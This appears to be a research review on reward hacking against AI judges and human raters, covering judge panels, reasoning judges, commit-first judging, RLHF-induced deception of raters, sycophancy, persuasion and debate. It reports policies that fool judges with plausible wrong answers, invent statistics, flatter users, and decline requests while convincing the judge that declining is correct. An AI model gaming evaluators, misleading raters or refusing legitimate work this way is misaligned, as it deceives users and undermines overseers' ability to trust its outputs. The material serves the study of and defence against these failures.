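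Wang's experiments remove the artificial restriction. The policies wrote worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and Wang trained them with GRPO against judges that never saw the answer. At the start of training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. The results for a policy of half a billion parameters, which started with an accuracy of 0.33, were as follows:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | In training steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
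|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 0.21 |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge accepted fewer errors and did less harm to the policy. But size was a poor guide across families, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. A better guide was how well the judge could separate the policy's right answers from its wrong ones before training. Across twelve pairings of judge and policy, this ability correlated at −0.69 with how deeply the policy eventually fooled the judge, though with so few pairings the true figure could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14.

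Lyu and colleagues found judges' accuracy on ordinary tests uninformative, but all their judges scored above 0.93, and the exploit was an empty answer, which no normal test would include. The errors in Wang's runs, by contrast, were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one solution, three children have drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the policy's total of 31 instead of 41.

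No judge in these runs clearly improved the policy's accuracy on new problems. Training on the correct answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the judges were the reason that policy didn't clearly improve in the other runs. The smaller policy didn't clearly benefit even from correct answers. But Wang's judges were small and had to answer yes or no without any working, so these results don't show how well a frontier model would judge if it had time to calculate.

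### Panels of judges

Several judges might catch errors that a single judge misses. Zhou tested the strictest version of this idea, a panel that accepts an answer only if a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all accept it. In the run shown in the first table, this panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. By then the Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so requiring the other two to agree lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

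Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how plausible the answer is. Suppose each of three judges accepts 60% of the wrong bus cases. If their errors were independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of these cases would pass all three. Suppose instead that half of the wrong cases look convincing, and that each judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 60% overall, but 38% of the wrong cases pass all three. If training then teaches the policy to make every wrong case look convincing, 73% pass all three.

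The argument covers unanimity, majority votes, averages and any other rule under which one more vote for a text can't hurt its chances. If greater plausibility makes every judge more likely to accept a text, it also makes the panel more likely to accept it. The weak point is the assumption that all the judges follow the same signal. A judge that looks up the traffic figures, or runs the program it is judging, has other grounds for rejection and could protect the panel.

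When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and acceptance by a 14-billion-parameter judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Earlier work that combined several reward models in the same way, which Zhou recounts, had been more hopeful. Coste and colleagues titled their 2023 paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

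Shared errors are common even when nobody is optimising against the judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

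effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

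Kohli's panel was never clearly better than its best member. It was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best judge, and fell behind the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two datasets. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by checking the answers, and it wasn't the same model on every dataset. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still prefer a panel to picking one blindly. People also disagree on many of the items, so a judge's "error" on those may be a reasonable minority view.

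Other studies also find limits to using several judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate their shared errors. In the rubric-scoring tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points worse. A panel can still reduce the effect of one judge's unusual preferences, but it protects much less against an invented figure, such as 12%, that all the judges rate as plausible.

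### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might catch errors it would otherwise miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests, which are closer to persuasive writing than arithmetic is. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons at length. It scored texts from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

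Reasoning and non-reasoning judges were about equally good on ordinary texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 0.88 and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.89. A difference emerged when Liu and colleagues trained three policies against them for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and let the gold judge's scores peak higher, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Liu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request, written by the gold judge. This improved its agreement slightly, to 0.90, but the policies still hacked it.

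Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do far better. Their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. They therefore did not show the usual sign of over-optimisation, a falling gold score.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from one policy, which had started as Llama 3.1 8B. In all of them, the model declined the user's request, added text that led the judge to regard declining as the right response, and praised its own answer. The gold judge gave a very high score to one such reply, to a user who had asked for an essay. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

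The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared answers with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. On the harder general prompts the policy scored only 39.1%, and the other two policies didn't do as well. But a second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used a related strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

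One of the control experiments suggests why the gold judge failed along with its imitators. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. One of these, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge as closely as the 4-billion-parameter imitator did (0.86 for both). Yet the policies trained against it still hacked it, and their gold scores fell. Greater accuracy therefore can't explain the imitator's apparent success. More likely, the imitators had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so text that exploited those weaknesses got high scores from both.

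Judges that reasoned for about 40 tokens were hacked more severely than those that used about 200, and the best gold scores came with judges that used nearly 1,000. But these comparisons rely only on the gold judge, which gave high scores to worthless answers, so we can't tell how much of the benefit was real. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges may well catch this trick. Mahmoud and colleagues' results with rubrics also suggest that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but doesn't end it.

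### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked best in Zhou's experiments was commit-first judging, in which the judge must write down its own answer before using the candidate answer, and the system accepts the candidate only if the two match. Zhou compared this with a prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the candidate if unsure, but did not require it to commit to an answer. The judge could see the candidate in both conditions. On 128 problems, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers with the comparison prompt and 1.2% with commit-first judging.

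If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge accepts a wrong candidate only when it has reached the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so the limit was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers seldom coincide. By the same reasoning, if a judge accepts 71.9% of wrong answers, the candidate must have influenced its supposedly independent solution.

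A stricter version, blind solving, hides the candidate from the judge. On the full set of 1,319 problems, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the policy trained against the ordinary judge. When Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward, the system accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The score stayed reliable, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics didn't improve.

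Zhou attributes the whole difference to the judge committing to an answer first, which may overstate the effect of commitment. Commit-first judging also replaces a score that the judge chooses with a comparison of two answers, and that alone removes some room for leniency. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the blind-solving judge could write up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, so some of the benefit there may have come from longer reasoning.

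The method also requires a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first. The gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate widened from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own programs were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

Newer and much stronger models have the same limitation. In Gozel's *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python functions in each of twelve rounds, and the two highest-scoring functions served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, in a standard evaluation package. One task was to merge number ranges that touch or overlap. In the first run, 90 of the 96 functions got a high score but failed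 hidden tests, and in the second run 93 did. The winning function wrongly merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4. The judge found the line responsible and correctly described what it did, but considered this the right behaviour and gave the function full marks.

With commit-first judging, no function that failed received a high score in either run. On another task, reading durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of faulty functions with high scores, from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so functions with the same fault matched it.

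Gozel also asked each judge to solve the tasks three times. Opus 4.8 solved the range task once and never solved the duration task. Its success as a commit-first judge of ranges may therefore have been partly luck, because if it had committed to a wrong answer, it would have rewarded the wrong functions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the range task all three times. When it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 functions in the run scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A developer can run such a test for a few pence before choosing a judge. The evidence comes from four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses evaluation systems.

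Developers have yet to adopt commit-first judging widely. Gozel examined the default judges in eight evaluation frameworks and found 24 for which it would make sense, but none used it. Nine were told to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, an arrangement that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers in Zhou's test.

### What could replace a matching answer

Commit-first judging also needs an answer that can be matched, and a case for free buses doesn't have one. A judge that wrote its own case first and then looked for a match would reject a better case that made different points. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports this kind of harm with summaries, where a reference summary led the judge to mark correct sentences as wrong. It concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many.

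Another comparison in the same study is more promising for judging arguments. On 500 pairs of answers, a judge given only the question had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. This rose to 0.919 when the judge was also given the correct answer, and to 0.852 when it was given relevant background knowledge instead. An argument about buses has no single correct version to give the judge, but a developer can provide background knowledge such as surveys and traffic counts.

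A judge could also commit to a list of what the sources support, instead of to an argument. Before reading the bus case, it would write down that traffic fell in one of the five cities and stayed the same in four. A case that mentioned only the city where traffic fell would then conflict with that list. Zhou suggests committed rubrics as future work, and nobody has yet tested them as a replacement for a matching answer. Existing results are mixed. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, adversarial answers never exploited rubrics based on a record of what the evidence permitted. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written before the judge saw any answer didn't stop the hacking. However, those rubrics described a good response to a request, not what a set of sources supported, and the judge that applied them didn't reason. With either kind of rubric, a model must still decide whether the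 text agrees with it, so the limit on false positives from exact matching no longer holds.

A program can do part of the matching without such judgement. It can check that every figure and quotation in the bus case appears in the supplied sources, that every citation leads to a real document, and that the text is under 200 words. Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that a judge's approval should never override a rejection by this kind of check. Wahi's systems automatically rewrote prompts for work such as contract review. In one case, the optimiser filled every explanation with terms that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

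Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the fixed rules in Wahi's system blocked or reversed thirteen changes. Six of these had a model reviewer's approval but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught them because it reran each prompt on labelled cases. Persuasive writing has few such cases, so a developer would have to rely more on the checks of the text itself.

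Another option is a score cap, which limits the total when a text has a serious defect. Suppose a bus case with an invented figure gets 10 points for relevance, 4 for evidence and 10 for style, or 24 in all. An honest case gets 8, 7 and 8, or 23. The first case wins because its higher scores for relevance and style outweigh its lower score for evidence. If the total were capped at 12 for any text with a figure that isn't in the sources, the first case would lose however good its style.

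How the cap is enforced probably matters. Wahi twice wrote capping rules into a judge's instructions for rating code, and neither attempt raised the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores above the original 46.3%. The judge could give the rules little weight, so Wahi proposes a mandatory version, still untested, in which one model argues that a defect is present, another verifies it, and the cap then applies automatically. The only change that raised agreement was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which increased agreement from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. That is 28 exact matches out of 54, compared with 25 under the original instructions, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

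Wahi also plants test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect result is a warning. A developer training a persuasive writer could occasionally ask for a bus case that cites a passenger survey when the sources contain none. If a text got full marks for its survey evidence, the developer would know that the judge was accepting made-up evidence, without reading thousands of outputs.

Fixed checks catch only the defects that somebody has specified. A program can confirm that a figure appears in a survey, but not that the survey supports the conclusion. Suppose the number of bus passengers rose by 40% after fares were abolished, because people who used to walk began to ride. An argument that quotes this figure accurately, cites its source and concludes that car traffic must have fallen would pass all these checks.

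## What happens when the judges are people

Human judges know things that a text leaves out, and they can read a survey for themselves. For example, a councillor who used to walk to work and now takes the free bus may see at once that a rise in passengers doesn't prove a fall in car traffic. But people also get tired, skim, and trust writers who sound sure of themselves. The problems that arise when a policy trains against people depend partly on what the developer measures.

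Ordinary RLHF aims for the approval of a rater, who reads the bus case and decides whether it is good, or whether its conclusion is right. A campaign for free buses would care more about opinion, measured by how much readers' support rises between surveys taken before and after they read the text. A bus company or a candidate wants readers to make a choice, such as a purchase or a vote. These targets can diverge. A councillor may admire the case and still oppose free buses, and a resident may find it clumsy but vote for the candidate who sent it. Of these readers, only a rater judging correctness has much reason to look for mistakes.

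### Raters looking for errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF can unintentionally make wrong answers harder for people to catch. Earlier experiments had told models to deceive people or rewarded them for known tricks. Wen and colleagues used a standard training method with rewards meant to resemble human judgement. People then graded outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

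In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. A rater who could read the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests on it. The 35 question raters were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 program raters were students with Python experience. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. The gold answers came from readers with no time limit for the questions, and from an average of 34 tests per problem for the programs.

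The training rewards were proxies for human verdicts. One question-answering policy was trained against a reward model that imitated earlier human verdicts on arguments, and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly try a few simple inputs. The results of this rule correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

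| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments while accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were judging wrong answers to the same problems each time. In the first experiment, they ended up misjudging more than half of the outputs, which is worse than chance.

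Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. One argument from that stage started by defending one answer and finished by supporting the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer, the arguments stayed consistent, and the faulty reasoning was harder to spot. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

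The trained programming policy produced wrong programs that passed every test the raters thought of, although it had no access to those tests. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They contained fewer of the slips that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong answer to the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

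Some of these changes would improve a correct answer, since any sensible rubric rewards a consistent argument with relevant evidence. But the policy learned to give wrong answers the same qualities, which removed the signs that had helped raters recognise errors.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted grew much less than in the main experiments. The imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was therefore responsible for most of the effect. But rewarding the right conclusion doesn't teach a policy to argue well for it, which is a problem for persuasive writing. The question-answering reward didn't depend on the arguments, so they were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered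 that they were unsure.

Wen and colleagues list the question-answering policy's input as the question and the two answers, without the passage. If that list is complete, the experiment was flawed, because the policy could only guess and RLHF had little chance of making it more accurate. However, some of the policy's arguments quoted the real passage, so the list may be incomplete. In programming, the policy's input included the whole problem, but passing two easy tests earned the full reward, so training gave no extra reward for handling harder cases. The policies were also small models from several generations ago, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

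### Convincing mistakes and agreeable ones

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with the user, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of reply to 266 common misconceptions: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing agreement with the mistake. To make the wrong replies as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

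The reward model used to train Claude 2 had been trained on both human and AI preferences. It scored the convincing mistake above the brief correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates its bias towards false replies, because the mistaken reply gave details and the brief correction didn't. It usually scored the explained correction above the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the mistake higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less often as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't always tell which reply was true. A wish for flattery can't explain their errors, because they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs.

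Sharma and colleagues also took 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the winning reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often scored a sycophantic reply highest when a truthful one was available.

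To test whether raters reward agreement more generally, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd-workers' preferences. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

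Later work makes the case against raters look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

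The datasets differed most on false claims about morals or personal relationships, where the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the instructions and to who does the rating. Chatbot Arena users pick whichever answer they like, whereas Community Alignment annotators may weigh the values involved. A language model labelled which claims were false and how agreeable each answer was, though its labels matched human verdicts on over 90% of test items.

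Human ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from five model families. Models that had only learned to predict text showed little tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint showed it. Some of those checkpoints had only reached the stage of imitating example answers, which comes before preference training, so preference training probably isn't the only cause.

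Some of people's apparent preference for agreement may also be a preference for courtesy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested rewrites of people's moral advice that were more receptive but kept the same conclusion. Participants averaged about 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 is a definite preference for the rewrite. A policy could earn that approval honestly, but Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not measuring how people perceive the answers, which makes courtesy and flattery hard to tell apart.

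### Changing people's opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured opinion directly. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

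They also optimised for persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their opinion most. This is best-of-N sampling with a proxy learned from real changes of opinion rather than from approval.

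Selection increased the change in opinion produced by two open Llama models by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, moved opinion by about 6 points without selection and about 9 with it, which matched the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

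Changing the instructions affected accuracy more. Telling models to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling them to be persuasive. But when told to use facts, GPT-4o's March 2025 version made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Conversations in those combinations therefore contained roughly seven times as many inaccurate claims as the overall average, about 6.6 instead of 0.9, but also more than three times as many accurate ones.

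These effects shrink with time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after a conversation and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, June 2026, since revised). A survey taken straight after people read a text would therefore be a poor proxy for lasting support.

### Information or deception

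The number of accurate claims is one reason not to equate training for persuasion with training for deception. Persuasion often works by telling people something they didn't know. If the bus case changes a councillor's mind by describing a survey she hadn't read, it has done what a good argument should do.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but persuasion didn't increase (the estimate was a fall of 0.73 points, which could be chance). This was a weak test because the two versions differed so little in accuracy. But across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, so falsehood seems to have been a by-product of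 persuasion rather than its cause.

Training can also affect accuracy and persuasiveness differently. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, instead of selecting replies with the reward model, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasiveness didn't change significantly.

In the 2026 experiments, models told to provide information changed opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for them and could win cash prizes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than coached debaters.

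Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These are associations, since nobody randomly varied whether individual claims were true.

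So the objection is right that a persuasive text need not deceive, and there is little evidence that lies persuade better than facts. But if a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, rewarding persuasion does nothing to discourage false claims. Once a model trained on that reward has used up the real surveys on free buses, it can keep raising its score by inventing more, and we can't tell from readers' opinions when it has started.

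### Winning purchases and votes

Hackenburg and colleagues tested donations separately because earlier work had found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6, which had not been trained on donations, raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write messages that an audience would prefer. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories, under instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini acted as the audience, playing 20 different people. It read two messages at a time and chose the one it preferred. The models learned to imitate the winning messages and, in a variant called text feedback, also to predict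 the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the source material.

The results for text feedback were as follows:

| Task | Policy | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
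| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not detect that either detail was invented.

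The results look more dramatic in the abstract than in the table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% amounts to about three extra messages out of 1,024. Llama won more often on social media while making fewer false claims, so competition doesn't always reward falsehood.

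The choice of simulated audience mattered too. When El and Zou described its members by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, the policies still learned to win. On average, false sales claims rose by 18%, but election disinformation didn't rise.

Real people took part in only one test, in which they compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its success rate with the simulated customers. This suggests that the simulation partly reflected human taste. It doesn't show that people rewarded the false claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise such claims.

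*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can steer real choices. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the products were secretly sponsored. With a search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a conversational model promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Because sponsorship was random, the sponsored books were no better on average, so a policy trained on such choices would earn reward without helping the reader.

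### Helping people judge better

More time might help raters catch more errors, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know from their study how much a few more minutes would have helped. Raters had three minutes, and used all of it, for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens and take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Readers without a time limit had supplied the correct answers, so people can do the task. In programming, raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes.

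Giving labellers more time doesn't necessarily stop a policy from learning to exploit their verdicts. One of the question-answering reward models was trained on verdicts from people with no time limit, and the policy trained against it produced the largest increase in accepted errors.

Raters had the source passage but not enough time to read it, and they accepted 65% to 70% of the trained policies' wrong answers. Checking quotations against the passage automatically would at least let raters spend their three minutes judging the reasoning.

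Wen and colleagues also trained and screened their raters. For the question-answering task, they hired 45 people, gave each of them ten practice items, and dismissed ten people for low accuracy, especially those who agreed with every argument. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 raters. The remaining raters were still misled. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training reduced their errors.

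Asking several people about each text removes some individual mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues suggest doing so to improve reward models. It should help less when the same convincing passage misleads everyone, for the reason Zhou gives about panels of models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, and rebalancing the data so that agreement isn't rewarded where users need correcting. Another option is to adjust the reward model after collecting the ratings. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Selecting replies by these scores produced fewer sycophantic ones, though still far more than with the ideal judge.

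Warning readers may not be enough. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labelling products as "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the model's influence. Automatic lie detection also failed in the one test by Wen and colleagues, which used a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar probe to identify flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, scoring 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. The probe in the Wen test did little better than guessing on the policy trained by ordinary RLHF.

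A second model can also write a critique of the text for the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by McAleese and colleagues, found that such critiques help people catch bugs. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues did test critiques on them. Help with ordinary bugs may not carry over to the errors that remain after a policy has trained against human judgement. The rater also has to assess the critique. If the second model writes that the bus case misreports a survey, a rater with no time to open the survey can only decide whether the case or the critique sounds more convincing.

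## Whether an opposing debater helps the judge

In a debate, the model defending the bus case can answer such a critique and the critic can reply, until the rater has only a small point to check. The defender might quote the survey's headline figure, and the critic might then cite a footnote to show that the survey covered only people without cars. The rater then has to read one footnote instead of the whole survey.

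*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through debate. Two models each state an answer to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Both models may choose the same answer, so the rules never force either one to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, a model trained to win debates would learn to be honest, even on questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

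### Why honest argument might win

One premise is that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the judge could reward both for seeming honest, both could do well by agreeing on the same falsehood. But a zero-sum game still rewards persuading the judge, whether or not the debater is honest. Honesty is a winning strategy only if two more premises hold. A false case must contain a flaw that the opponent can find, and the debaters must be able to narrow their dispute to a step that the judge can check.

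A zero-sum debate can also favour whoever speaks last, because that debater can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer. Irving and colleagues observed this in a small experiment without language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest program won 74.4% of the time, or 88.9% if its opponent had to name its digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest program won 81.5% of debates when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With it, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%, so the commitment removed most of the advantage of moving second. Irving and colleagues also suggest having the debaters speak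 simultaneously, running each debate in both orders, or giving the first speaker a head start in points.

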